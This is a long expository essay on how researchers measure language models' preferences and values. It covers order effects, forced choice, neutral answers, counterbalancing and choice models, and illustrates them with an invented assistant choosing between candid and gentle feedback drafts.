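| Comparing two letters or rating each one separately | 3 of 6 |
| Using a scale with four, five or six points | 5 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or rating at once | 3 of 6 |

Changing the length of the scale affected answers most often, but only slightly. Asking the models to give reasons before answering produced the largest shifts, especially on whether they favoured long-term or short-term thinking. In a separate test using survey questions, reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of words often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, likewise found that models answered inconsistently when survey options were reordered, and that they agreed more closely with human cultures when they were not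 forced to pick an answer.

The unanimous "No preference" answers are good evidence that GPT-4o's ranking of countries depended on the format, but they don't prove that the model valued all the lives equally. Developers train models to give inoffensive answers, and "No preference" is the obvious inoffensive answer here. It is also the middle option on the scale, and people, at least, tend to choose middle options.

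A model can say it is neutral and still make lopsided choices. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models play a user with described tastes, such as no preference between vivid and muted colours. When the researchers changed only the user's attitude to risk, the models' choice of a phone-case colour often changed too. Depending on the model, choices shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 38 to 76 per cent of the 477 constructed situations. Yet when asked directly, the models correctly reported that the user had no preference.

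Those models were playing a character, so the result doesn't directly apply to GPT-4o's own answers. But it suggests a way to reconcile the two findings about countries. GPT-4o may have had no settled view about whose lives matter more, and associations from its training may have swayed its answer whenever it had to choose.

### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

In an appendix on order effects, Mazeika and colleagues argue that forced choice does not prevent a model from expressing indifference. When the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in both orders and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They see this as a learned way of expressing indifference, so they think pooling the answers from both orders correctly gives each option 50 per cent.

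Their example is a choice between a car and a sum of money.

| Sum offered | Answer with the money as A | Answer with the car as A | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B, the car | A, the car | Car |
| $3,000 | A, the money | A, the car | None |
| $10,000 | A, the money | B, the money | Money |

GPT-4o's choices depended on the options, since it switched from the car to the money as the sum grew. An observer who saw only the $3,000 question might have thought the model had no preferences about cars and money.

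But the six answers don't show that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000. Suppose the car was worth $4,000 to it, and listing either option as A made that option seem worth $2,000 more. Then $3,000 would seem worth $5,000 when listed as A and beat the car, while the car would seem worth $6,000 when listed as A and beat the money. The answers at $1,000 and $10,000 would also match the table. In this example, GPT-4o prefers the car to $3,000, but too weakly to overcome its bias towards A. If GPT-4o did value the two equally, a few extra dollars should have settled the choice, but the jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is far too large to test that.

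Mazeika and colleagues also found that pooling both orders made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better in a wide range of models. They call this strong evidence that order effects express indifference. The improvement is a good reason to pool the orders, but the other explanation predicts it too. The Thurstone model has no term for position, so removing the influence of position should improve its fit whether or not the language model was indifferent.

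They also reported that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across seven languages, changes of punctuation and spelling, different phrasings of the question, different option labels, and long software logs placed before the question. The whole ranking is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one prompt. But a correlation across many varied outcomes depends mostly on the large differences, such as the one between an asteroid strike and a free kayak. It can stay high while the order of a few similar outcomes changes, and it is weak evidence of whether an exchange rate is two or ten.

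### The debate over what the question meant

In an online debate about the paper, a critic used the released code to test another explanation. The original prompts might offer a choice between 600 Christians saved from terminal illness and 500 Muslims saved from it, leaving out what happened to the other group. The critic suspected that the models were choosing the better piece of news. News that someone has been saved also implies that they were ill, and the illness may be more surprising in some places than in others.

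The critic therefore rewrote each option to state who was saved and who died. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities, although the exchange rates still weren't exactly 1.

Mazeika replied that the prompts were meant to be about the state of the world that the news implied. He added that terminal illness occurs everywhere, and that the magnitudes had stayed much the same when the prompt specified people "who would otherwise die". The two never agreed on whether the original wording made clear that saving one group meant losing the other. If it didn't, the rewritten prompt was a different question, and a different answer to it is not strictly a framing effect.

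Mazeika also said that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, and he compared the values measured with and without reasoning to slow and fast thinking in people. He accepted that a model does not have one utility function for all circumstances, which matters more than the dispute over wording. The original study showed that GPT-4o's quick answers formed a fairly orderly ranking within one format, but its critics showed that the sizes of the differences depended on how the question was asked, and that offering a neutral answer could make them disappear. Neither result shows what GPT-4o would have done if lives had depended on its decision.

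GPT-4o is an old model now and its exchange rates are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the method. In June 2026, for example, the investment questions in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* ended with the words "I choose Option". The models did not reason first and had to reply with a single letter.

### When order breaks a tie and when it changes the winner

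An order effect is fairly harmless if it only decides between options that the model values equally, but more serious if it makes the model choose a worse option over a better one. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tried to distinguish these cases by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

Their example also applies to the assistant. Suppose the gentle draft is worth 5.1, the candid one is worth 5, and being listed first adds 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the assistant always picks the draft with the higher total. A higher temperature adds random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 to the value of the draft listed first.

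| Order | Choice at temperature zero | Chance of gentle with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Candid first | Candid | 37.5% |
| Gentle first | Gentle | 87.5% |
| Both orders pooled | 50% each | 62.5% |

At temperature zero, the assistant seems to have no preference once the researcher pools the orders. At higher temperatures, sampling noise sometimes cancels the advantage of being first, which reveals that the assistant prefers the gentle draft. Yin and colleagues call such a preference *fragile*.

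"Fragile Preferences" tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, which are all small, old models. In one task, the models chose a paint colour for a child's room from pairs of similar quality, in four quality groups. At temperature zero, every model picked the same position at least 98 per cent of the time in every group, which made the models appear indifferent between the colours. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and group showed a significant preference for a particular colour, so some of the apparent indifference had concealed a preference. The same happened with job applicants' CVs, where in one case a model chose one CV 1.5 times as often as another.

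The direction of the order effect also depended on quality. All three models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. This fits poorly with the idea that a model defaults to a fixed letter when it has no preference, since there is no obvious reason for the default to differ between attractive and ugly colours. With three options, GPT-4o mini sometimes favoured the middle position. In one group of colours it chose the middle option every time at temperature zero, which a careless observer could mistake for a compromise effect.

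Order also matters when a model acts as an agent. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, choose between pairs of products in a simulated online shop. They ran more than 80,000 trials and gave the same pairs to 30 people. Viewing order changed people's choices by 4 percentage points. The agents were more sensitive than people to order, ratings, prices and persuasive messages, and the largest of these effects exceeded 90 points.

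Other choices are much more stable. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit, about careers, friendships and relationships, to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they reversed the order of the two options, about 92.5 per cent of the choices stayed the same.

These findings are compatible because Yin and colleagues deliberately paired options of similar quality, while a real dilemma often contains details that favour one side. But if every flip in a set of dilemmas favoured the same value, a flip rate of 7.5 per cent would move that value's share of the choices by 7.5 points, which could easily change its place in a close ranking.

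### How pooling both orders can hide a preference

Researchers usually deal with order effects by *counterbalancing*, which means showing each option first half the time. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) compare this to testing a student who always ticks the first answer without reading the questions. If the examiner swaps the answers on half the papers, the student seems to favor neither answer.

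They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, such as trade-offs at work, and collected 40 answers from each model to each dilemma. They summarised how decisive a model was with this index:

index = average over the dilemmas of |P − 0.5| × 2

P is the share of answers across both orders that favour one particular side. A model that always takes a firm side scores 1. A model that splits evenly on every dilemma scores 0, and so does a model that gives the same letter in both orders, which Won and colleagues call a *position lock*. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 trials of each order, so its pooled result was exactly 50 per cent.

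They then asked the least decisive models the same questions in different ways.

| Model and means of access | Index | Dilemmas with the same usual letter in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, subscription client | 0.34 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct connection | 0.66 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 0.64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, client with little room for reasoning | 0.06 | 100% |
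| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 22% |

A model that chose at random would look locked on about 34 per cent of the dilemmas, so the 22 per cent in the reasoning conditions is not evidence of a lock. For Opus, the index rose when the researchers stopped using the subscription client, before they turned reasoning on. Reasoning then reduced the lock further but did not make the choices more decisive.

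This is the best evidence against treating a fixed letter as proof of indifference. DeepSeek looked neutral on nearly everything under one setup but took clear sides on many of the same dilemmas under another. Won and colleagues claim only that the first result measured the model's tendency to pick a particular letter, not that the second shows its true values. The comparison also complicates Mazeika's remark about reasoning. Reasoning can weaken a preference that a quick answer exaggerated, as with the exchange rates, or reveal one that a fixed letter had concealed.

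### What "Depends" does to a ranking of values

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how the permitted answers affect the match between the values models profess and those they act on. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by how often each one won. They also ranked the values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In some versions the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", but the rankings excluded these answers.

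| Answers allowed when comparing values | Answers allowed in dilemmas | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two only | Two only | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers too | Two only | Much closer |
| Neutral answers too | Neutral answers too | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 in the first version to about 0.7 in the second, probably because neutral answers removed the weak comparisons from the ranking of professed values. In the third version, many models gave neutral answers to most dilemmas, which left few decisive choices for building the second ranking. The fall in the correlation is therefore poor evidence that models act against their values.

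Mahajan and colleagues count both "Depends" and "Equal Preference" as neutral, but the two answers mean different things in a study of value conflict. An assistant that says its choice between candour and gentleness depends on the deadline may care a great deal about both, while one that says it prefers them equally may not care about either.

### Whether a fitted ranking predicts anything else

Other models make orderly forced choices too, not only GPT-4o. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstone utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, about animals, religions, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices on average, and 93 per cent of those about countries.

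The researchers then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They told a model that it was in a competition, and that if its essay, grant summary, incident report or translation won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which of the two pieces was better, without being told which outcome went with each.

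| Difference between the two prompts | First version judged better |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging to do well, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The figure for high-ranked outcomes is indistinguishable from chance. Simple urging improved the models' work, so they had room to do better. Consequences also had some effect, since a harmful outcome made the work worse. The null result therefore can't be due only to judges missing differences or to the sponsor having no effect on the models.

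Zhou and Ackerman show that a coherent ranking need not act as an incentive, but that is only one way a preference might matter. A person may sincerely prefer one charity to another without writing a better essay for its sake, especially if the prize is plainly fictional. Similarly, a model might still follow its ranking when allocating money or giving advice.

### Whether models rank moral values consistently

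Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether forced moral choices form a ranking before averaging. They showed five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle such as loyalty, fairness or physical care, and asked which violation was worse. They used six levels of severity and showed each pair in both orders, which gave twelve sets of choices per model and sixty in all.

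In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking of the seven principles matched the model's more probable answer to every pair. The models followed that ranking with a probability of at least 90 per cent on every pair in only 8 sets. A random utility model, which mixes several rankings, could account for only 13 sets.

This is still much more consistency than chance would produce. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, the results would fit a single ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. Some of these changes may be trivial, since swapping two neighbouring principles counts as a change, but others were not. In one set, Grok ranked harm to someone's body as the worst violation, then ranked it second from last when the order was reversed.

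When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models had a complete and consistent ranking, and the four rankings were very similar. For at least three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can create order even when there is none in the data. The invented figures below show how often an assistant judges the first breach of a value to be worse than the second.

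| Comparison | One order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty against kindness | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Kindness against loyalty | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Honesty against loyalty | 30% | 90% | 60% |

In the first column, honesty beats kindness, kindness beats loyalty, and loyalty beats honesty. In the second column, the cycle runs the other way. The average ranks honesty first, kindness second and loyalty third, but the assistant didn't follow that ranking in either option order.

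Mazeika and colleagues also pooled both orders before looking for cycles, which may have contributed to the coherence they found. Pooling probably doesn't explain all of it, because many of their outcomes were so different that any sensible ranking would keep them apart. Wasson and colleagues read the answers from the probabilities of the first word, before the model did any reasoning, so their results may not hold for a model that reasons first.

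### False conflict and hidden conflict

Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks an assistant to choose between the candid and gentle drafts, then pools the results from both presentation orders. Four quite different assistants could produce the same pooled result.

| Assistant | Sends candid when it is listed first | Sends candid when it is listed second | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
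| Slightly prefers the candid draft, but has a stronger pull towards "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Has no preference and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cares strongly about both values, with weights that vary from one request to the next | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Of the four assistants, only the last is certain to have a conflict between honesty and kindness. A researcher who treats an even split as a sign of conflict will find conflict in all four, while one who treats it as indifference will miss the conflict in the last. Reporting results separately for each option order identifies the assistants with a strong pull towards "A", but it can't distinguish the indifferent assistant from the conflicted one.

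Without counterbalancing, an assistant's habit of always answering "A" can produce other errors. If the candid draft always comes first, the assistant looks wholly devoted to honesty, which hides any conflict it has. If the order varies between dilemmas and the researcher ignores it, the assistant seems to favor honesty in some dilemmas and kindness in others.

Forcing a choice creates false conflict when the assistant has no preference and something irrelevant decides the answer. If an association favours the candid draft in stories about work and the gentle one in stories about families, the assistant may appear to have two competing principles. Forced choice can also hide a real conflict. If an assistant's answer would depend on the user's deadline but the question doesn't mention one, the assistant might pick the gentle draft every time, and its answers would look like those of an assistant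 with no doubts.

A neutral option helps only if the researcher keeps the neutral answers in the results. Suppose the assistant answers "Depends" in 80 of 100 dilemmas, chooses honesty in 18 and kindness in 2. If the researcher counts only the decisive answers, honesty scores 90 per cent and the two values seem hardly ever to compete, although most of the competition may be in the 80 dilemmas left out.

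## How to test whether values or presentation cause an inconsistency

To find out why an assistant's choices vary, a researcher has to change one possible cause at a time and hold the others constant. The researcher can work out which changes to make from a model of choice that has a separate term for each cause.

### A model with terms for value, menu and frame

Suppose the attraction of option x is

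U(x | menu, frame) = V(x) + M(x, menu) + F(x, frame)

V is the option's weighted score on the agent's values, and it is the same in every setting. M is the amount that the other options on the menu add or take away. F is the amount that the wording, position or label adds or takes away. In the *logit* version of the random utility model, the log-odds of choosing x over y are U(x) − U(y), so a difference of 0 means a 50 per cent chance of choosing x, and a difference of 1 means a 73 per cent chance.

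In this invented case, honesty adds 2.0 to the log-odds of sending the candid draft rather than the gentle one, and kindness subtracts 2.4. Listing the candid draft before the gentle one adds 0.5, and listing it after subtracts 0.5. Including the clumsier candid draft adds 0.7. The table gives the candid draft's share of the choices between the two original drafts.

| Menu | Candid before gentle | Candid after gentle |
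|---|---|---|
| Two drafts | 52% | 29% |
| With the clumsier candid draft | 69% | 45% |

The assistant's favourite changes from cell to cell, although its values are the same in all four. But the terms don't always add together. A frame that draws attention to honesty multiplies honesty's weight, so it has more effect when more honesty is at stake.

In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) study how framing affects choice when the menu stays fixed. In their model, a seller displays or recommends some of the options. An option x is worth u(x) + v(x) if it is displayed or recommended and u(x) if it isn't, where v(x) is never negative. Both u and v can vary between people and between one person's choices on different occasions, so the model allows a person to waver between honesty and kindness by any amount.

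Even this flexible model rules out some results. In one of their examples, 70 per cent of people choose product a when the seller recommends nothing, 45 per cent when the seller recommends only b or only c, and 10 per cent when the seller recommends both. No mixture of people who fit the model could produce these figures, although they look like an ordinary response to advertising. Anyone who gives up a when the seller recommends both rivals must prefer at least one of them to a, and so would also give up a if the seller recommended only that rival. Recommending b alone lowers a's share by 25 points, and so does recommending c alone, so recommending both can lower it by at most 50 points, which would leave at least 20 per cent choosing a.

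When the data fit a simpler, Luce-style version of the model, a researcher can calculate the boost from two choice rates. Suppose the assistant sends the candid draft 40 per cent of the time without a label and 60 per cent with a "recommended" label. Without the label, the draft has a strength of 0.4 and the alternatives have a combined strength of 0.6. To be chosen 60 per cent of the time against the same alternatives, the draft needs a strength of 0.9, so the label adds 0.5.

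*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the menu term. Its neural network splits an option's utility into a base value, an effect from each other option, an effect from each pair of other options, and so on. A decoy has a positive effect on its target, and a near-duplicate has a negative effect on the option it resembles. In a compromise effect, a pair of extreme options has a positive effect on the option between them.

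One test of the method used invented market shares for soft drinks. Coke and 7-Up split the market evenly when they are the only drinks, but adding Pepsi cuts Coke to 1 per cent and leaves 7-Up at 50 per cent. The fitted network correctly showed that Pepsi lowers Coke's utility relative to 7-Up's. On real data about how people in the San Francisco area travel to the shops, a version limited to the effects of single rivals and pairs of rivals fitted almost as well as one that included groups of rivals of every size.

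Choices identify only relative effects, so the odds between the candid and gentle drafts are the same whether the clumsier draft raises the candid one by 0.7 or lowers the gentle one by 0.7. DeepHalo ignores the order of the options by design, so a researcher who always lists the added draft last can't use it to tell a menu effect from an order effect. The researcher should randomize the draft's position.

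### Rankings that no presentation reverses

Another approach avoids estimating these terms and keeps only the comparisons that hold under every presentation. *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) describes each choice problem as a menu A and a frame f, such as a list order, a default option or a deadline. Under its rule, x ranks above y only if the agent picks x from the pair in every frame.

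*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) uses a stricter rule that also covers larger menus. Under this rule, x ranks above y only if the agent never picks y from a menu that contains x, in any presentation that counts. Bernheim and Rangel want to judge when a change makes a person better off without a theory of what the person really wants.

Their ranking can't go in a circle, however erratic the choices are. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. On a menu of all three, x would rule out y, y would rule out z, and z would rule out x, leaving the agent nothing to pick. But it has to pick something, so at least one of the three rankings must be false.

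The assistant sent the gentle draft from the pair and the candid one from the larger menu, so the rule ranks neither above the other. But "never" is too strict for an agent whose choices vary at random. In the first invented figures, the assistant sent the clumsier candid draft 5 per cent of the time when the better one was also available, so the rule leaves those two unranked as well, although the preference is obvious. A more workable version would require x to be chosen more often than y on every menu and in every presentation. This ranking can't go in a circle either if the researcher also offers all the options together, because on that menu x can't be chosen more often than y, y more often than z, and z more often than x.

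A ranking that holds in every frame may reflect attention as well as preference. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who considers only the most noticeable options on a menu and picks the best of those. The frame is the number of options considered. For this person, x beats y in every frame only if x is both better and more noticeable, so the rule treats attention exactly like preference. When the rule leaves two drafts unranked, they may be tied, the assistant's values may conflict over them, or one may have benefited from its position.

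### Why a choice rate cannot reveal conflict

Very different values can produce the same choice rate, because the rate depends only on the total difference between the two options.

| Assistant | Honesty's contribution | Kindness's contribution | Total | Sends the candid draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | +3 | −2 | +1 | 73% |
| Untorn | +1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |

One assistant may care a good deal about both honesty and kindness, which conflict on a particular question, while another has only a mild leaning towards honesty and no interest in kindness. Their answers will look the same however many times a researcher repeats that question. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to change how much honesty or kindness is at stake.

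### Splitting the disagreement into two parts

A researcher can at least work out how much of an assistant's disagreement with itself goes with the presentation. Let p_f be the rate at which the assistant sends the candid draft in presentation f, and let p be the average rate over equally frequent presentations. Then

p(1 − p) = Var(p_f) + mean of p_f(1 − p_f)

The left side is half the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ. Var(p_f), the variance of the rates, measures disagreement between presentations. The last term measures disagreement within a presentation, when the assistant answers exactly the same question more than once. Here are three cases with two presentations each.

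| Rates in the two presentations | Average rate | Total | Between | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Presentation accounts for all of the disagreement in the first case, none of it in the second, and three-eighths of it (0.09 of 0.24) in the third.

Small samples exaggerate the between-presentation part of the inconsistency. If the true rate is 50 per cent in both presentations and the researcher collects ten answers to each, the gap between the observed rates has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With 400 answers to each, the standard deviation is about 3.5 points.

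The within part still combines the effects of indifference, sampling noise and weights that change between requests. It also includes the effect of anything the researcher changes without recording, such as the labels on the drafts.

The between part is not free of values either, since a frame can work by drawing attention to one of them.

Cheung and Masatlioglu's model gives another way to measure the influence of presentation. Suppose the assistant sends the candid draft 70 per cent of the time when only that draft is labelled "recommended", and 10 per cent of the time when only the gentle draft is. In their model, the assistant would send the candid draft 10 per cent of the time and the gentle draft 30 per cent of the time regardless of the labels. Its choice depends on the labels the other 60 per cent of the time. Several mixtures of behaviour can explain that 60 per cent equally well,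 even if the researcher also tests labelling both drafts and labelling neither.

### What each explanation predicts

Further tests can narrow down the causes. Each column below describes one cause acting alone, though a real assistant may combine them.

| Test | Presentation | A near-tie with noise | Conflicting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show both orders | The choice follows position | About 50% in both orders | The same rate in both orders |
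| Compare with neutral paraphrases | Slanted wording has more effect than a paraphrase | Any rewording may change the choice | Paraphrases have little effect |
| Add mirrored decoys | Each decoy helps its own target | No regular pattern | No change |
| Add a copy | The total for a value depends on the number of drafts | The total depends on whether the drafts share their noise | The total stays the same if the weights vary |
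| Allow a neutral answer | The odds between the drafts may change | "Equally good" | "It depends" |
| Vary what is at stake | Little response | A small change settles the choice | Each value pulls its own way |
| Improve one draft slightly | The choice still follows position | The improved draft nearly always wins | The improved draft may still often lose |

Suppose a developer applies these tests, in this order, to the assistant from the start of this section, without knowing the numbers behind its choices.

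With two drafts, it sends the candid one 52 per cent of the time when that draft comes first and 29 per cent when it comes second. Position clearly matters, but something else favours the gentle draft. If position were the only influence, the two rates would add up to 100 per cent, because the gentle draft would gain as much from coming first as the candid one does. They add up to 81. The difference between the two orders accounts for only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

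A factual question is a useful control. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asked language models to compare pairs of items in both orders, with reworded questions and random labels. Some questions were about jokes or moral dilemmas, while others had right answers, such as which US city has more people. A city's population doesn't depend on values, so if a model's answers about cities fit several rankings better than one, the extra rankings don't represent extra values. The developer could also ask the assistant which draft is longer. If position affects that answer too, the order effect is not specific to honesty and kindness.

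The developer next establishes a paraphrase baseline, which Hwang and colleagues used to measure framing effects beyond those of ordinary rewording. The developer rewords the request ten times without favouring either draft. The candid draft was chosen 41 per cent of the time on average over both orders, and the rate varies between 37 and 44 per cent across the paraphrases. A decoy or a slanted message would need a separate explanation only if it moved the rate outside that range.

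The clumsier candid draft has a larger effect. Over both orders, it raises the candid draft's share of the choices between the original two from 41 to 57 per cent. The developer then replaces it with a mirrored decoy, a clumsier gentle draft that scores 3 for honesty and 7 for kindness, and the candid draft's share drops to 26 per cent. Each decoy helped the draft it resembled, so the menu is the likelier cause. If seeing any third draft had made the assistant care more about honesty, both decoys would have raised the candid draft's share.

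The assistant may still be treating the third draft as a clue to what the user wants, so the developer tells it that a program picked that draft at random. The shifts stay the same in this example, so the assistant was probably not drawing conclusions about the user.

An exact copy of the gentle draft comes next. If each draft had its own independent noise, as in Luce's rule, the candid draft's share would fall from 41 to about 26 per cent. It stays at 40, which fits weights that vary between requests but also fits an assistant that noticed the copy, so this is weak evidence of conflict. (Jev, the commercial decision model, fell between Luce's rule and elimination by aspects when Rajput and colleagues tried this with a paraphrase.)

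The test should include separate neutral answers for "the drafts are equally good" and "it depends on something I don't know". Even one neutral answer can change the result, as when GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappeared once it could say "No preference". The assistant says "equally good" 3 times in 100 and "it depends" 45 times, usually adding that it would like to know about the deadline. This suggests a value conflict, provided that its answers change when the developer supplies a deadline.

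A language model that never says "I can't decide" may still lack a ranking of the options. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models read a description of someone's preferences and had to work out which bundle of goods that person would prefer. When the description didn't settle the question, they almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", though they got every matching question right when it did. These questions were about someone else's preferences, but a model may be just as unlikely to answer "can't decide" about its own choices.

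### Varying the stakes

The most direct test for conflict is to vary how much of each value is at stake while keeping the presentation the same. The developer can make honesty more important by making the fault in the plot more serious, or make kindness more important by making the user more easily hurt. The table compares this assistant with one that would choose the same way in the original case but cares only slightly about kindness and not at all about honesty. The table leaves out the effect of position.

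| Change | Honesty +2.0, kindness −2.4 | Honesty 0, kindness −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% candid | 40% candid |
| Twice as much honesty at stake | 83% | 40% |
| Twice as much kindness at stake | 6% | 31% |

The first assistant responds strongly in both directions, so it must give both values considerable weight. The developer learns more about conflict from one round of this test than from repeating the original question any number of times.

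However, an assistant that only tries to please users might respond in the same way, because a writer with a serious plot fault may want to hear about it and a fragile writer may not. The developer can reduce this problem by having every user say what feedback they want and varying only the facts about the story and its author.

The same test can show whether a frame changes the weights. If stressing the deadline only makes the candid draft more attractive by a fixed amount, a more serious plot fault will move the log-odds equally far whether or not the message stresses the deadline. If the stress raises honesty's weight, a more serious fault will move the log-odds further when the message stresses the deadline. Sun and colleagues looked for such changes in weight with price and quality, and mostly did not find the full pattern.

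### The small-improvement test

The last test distinguishes options that are equally good from options that can't be ranked. It comes from an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. But it doesn't seem to be, so the original two careers apparently aren't equal either.

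The developer corrects a misspelt name in the gentle draft. The assistant picks the corrected version over the old one 97 per cent of the time, so it detects the correction and prefers the corrected version. But when the corrected gentle draft is compared with the candid draft, the candid draft's share falls only from 41 to 38 per cent. Correcting a name in the candid draft instead raises its share only from 41 to 43 per cent. If the assistant had been close to indifferent between the original drafts, correcting the gentle one should have made it win nearly every time.

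The developer must compare the old and new versions to rule out that the improvement was too small to notice. Position can also hide a small improvement, so the developer must run this test in both orders.

Passing or failing this test doesn't settle whether values conflict. If honesty favored one draft exactly as much as kindness favored the other, and their weights never changed, the drafts would tie, and correcting a name in one would decide the choice even though the values conflict. When a small improvement doesn't decide it, the weights may vary between requests, or the assistant may have no settled way of comparing the drafts. Repeating the question within one conversation might distinguish these possibilities, but a language model that can see its earlier answer may just repeat it.

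Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the test can't prove that two options are strictly incomparable, because words such as "better" may instead be too vague to apply to them. This distinction matters less to the developer than to a philosopher, because the drafts are not clearly equal in either case.

On these results, the added draft caused the assistant's reversal. Honesty and kindness do conflict in this assistant, but the conflict was just as strong when it sent the gentle draft as when it sent the candid one. If the assistant had instead chosen one draft but scored the other higher, the developer would have needed a different test, such as the fixed reference option that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used for bets.

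### Which presentations to count

These averages depend on the presentations in the sample. If nine in ten lists put the candid draft first, its average rate in the two-draft case is 50 per cent instead of 41. The between part of the disagreement also changes. For an assistant that always picks the first draft, it is 0.25 when the two orders are equally common and 0.09 when one order makes up 90 per cent of the sample. A researcher should therefore report the rate in each presentation as well as the average.

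Rules that accept a ranking only if it holds in every frame have a similar problem, since adding frames can only remove rankings. Salant and Rubinstein describe a buyer who multiplies each product's value by its number of advertisements and picks the product with the highest result. With enough advertisements, any product can win, so no ranking holds in every frame, no matter how firm the buyer's tastes are.

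Some apparent frames carry information. Salant and Rubinstein don't count these as frames, and give the example of a matchmaker, whose choice of a man should depend on which woman he is to meet. A "recommended" label is harder to classify, because the assistant has a reason to consider it if the user's editor attached it but not if a program attached it at random. A researcher who treats both labels as presentation will record a sensible response to advice as inconsistency.

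Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A red car would still be red, so its colour belongs to the option. The time of the choice, or a number the person happened to see just before it, belongs to the act of choosing and so counts as presentation. By this standard, the words of a draft are part of the option, while its place in the list is presentation. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other people may draw the line elsewhere. When they do, the method at least shows which difference in where they drew it led to the different conclusions.

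### Why behaviour alone is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a *reward function*, which represents what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's good sense and biases. Even if the developer could observe the assistant in every possible situation, they would see only the behaviour that its reward function and planner produce together.

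Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because an observer can always suppose a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Here are four explanations of the same choices by the assistant.

| What it wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Honest and kind replies | Fairly well, but decoys affect it |
| Dishonest and unkind replies | In the way that would suit the opposite wants |
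| To send exactly the drafts that it sends | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed response to each situation |

The third explanation contains no inconsistency. It moves the menu term M into the value term V, so the assistant wants to send the candid draft whenever a clumsier version is on the menu.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual preference for the simplest explanation that fits doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Given a program for the behaviour, the third and fourth explanations need only a few more lines. The second is almost exactly as long as the first, since it only reverses the sign of the wants and adds a matching reversal to the planner. The first, which most people would find sensible, must also specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem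 to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The results about the second, third and fourth explanations are proofs that hold for any reasonable programming language. The claim that the sensible explanation is much longer rests on informal arguments, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. The proofs alone show that an observer cannot use simplicity to choose between a set of values and its exact opposite.

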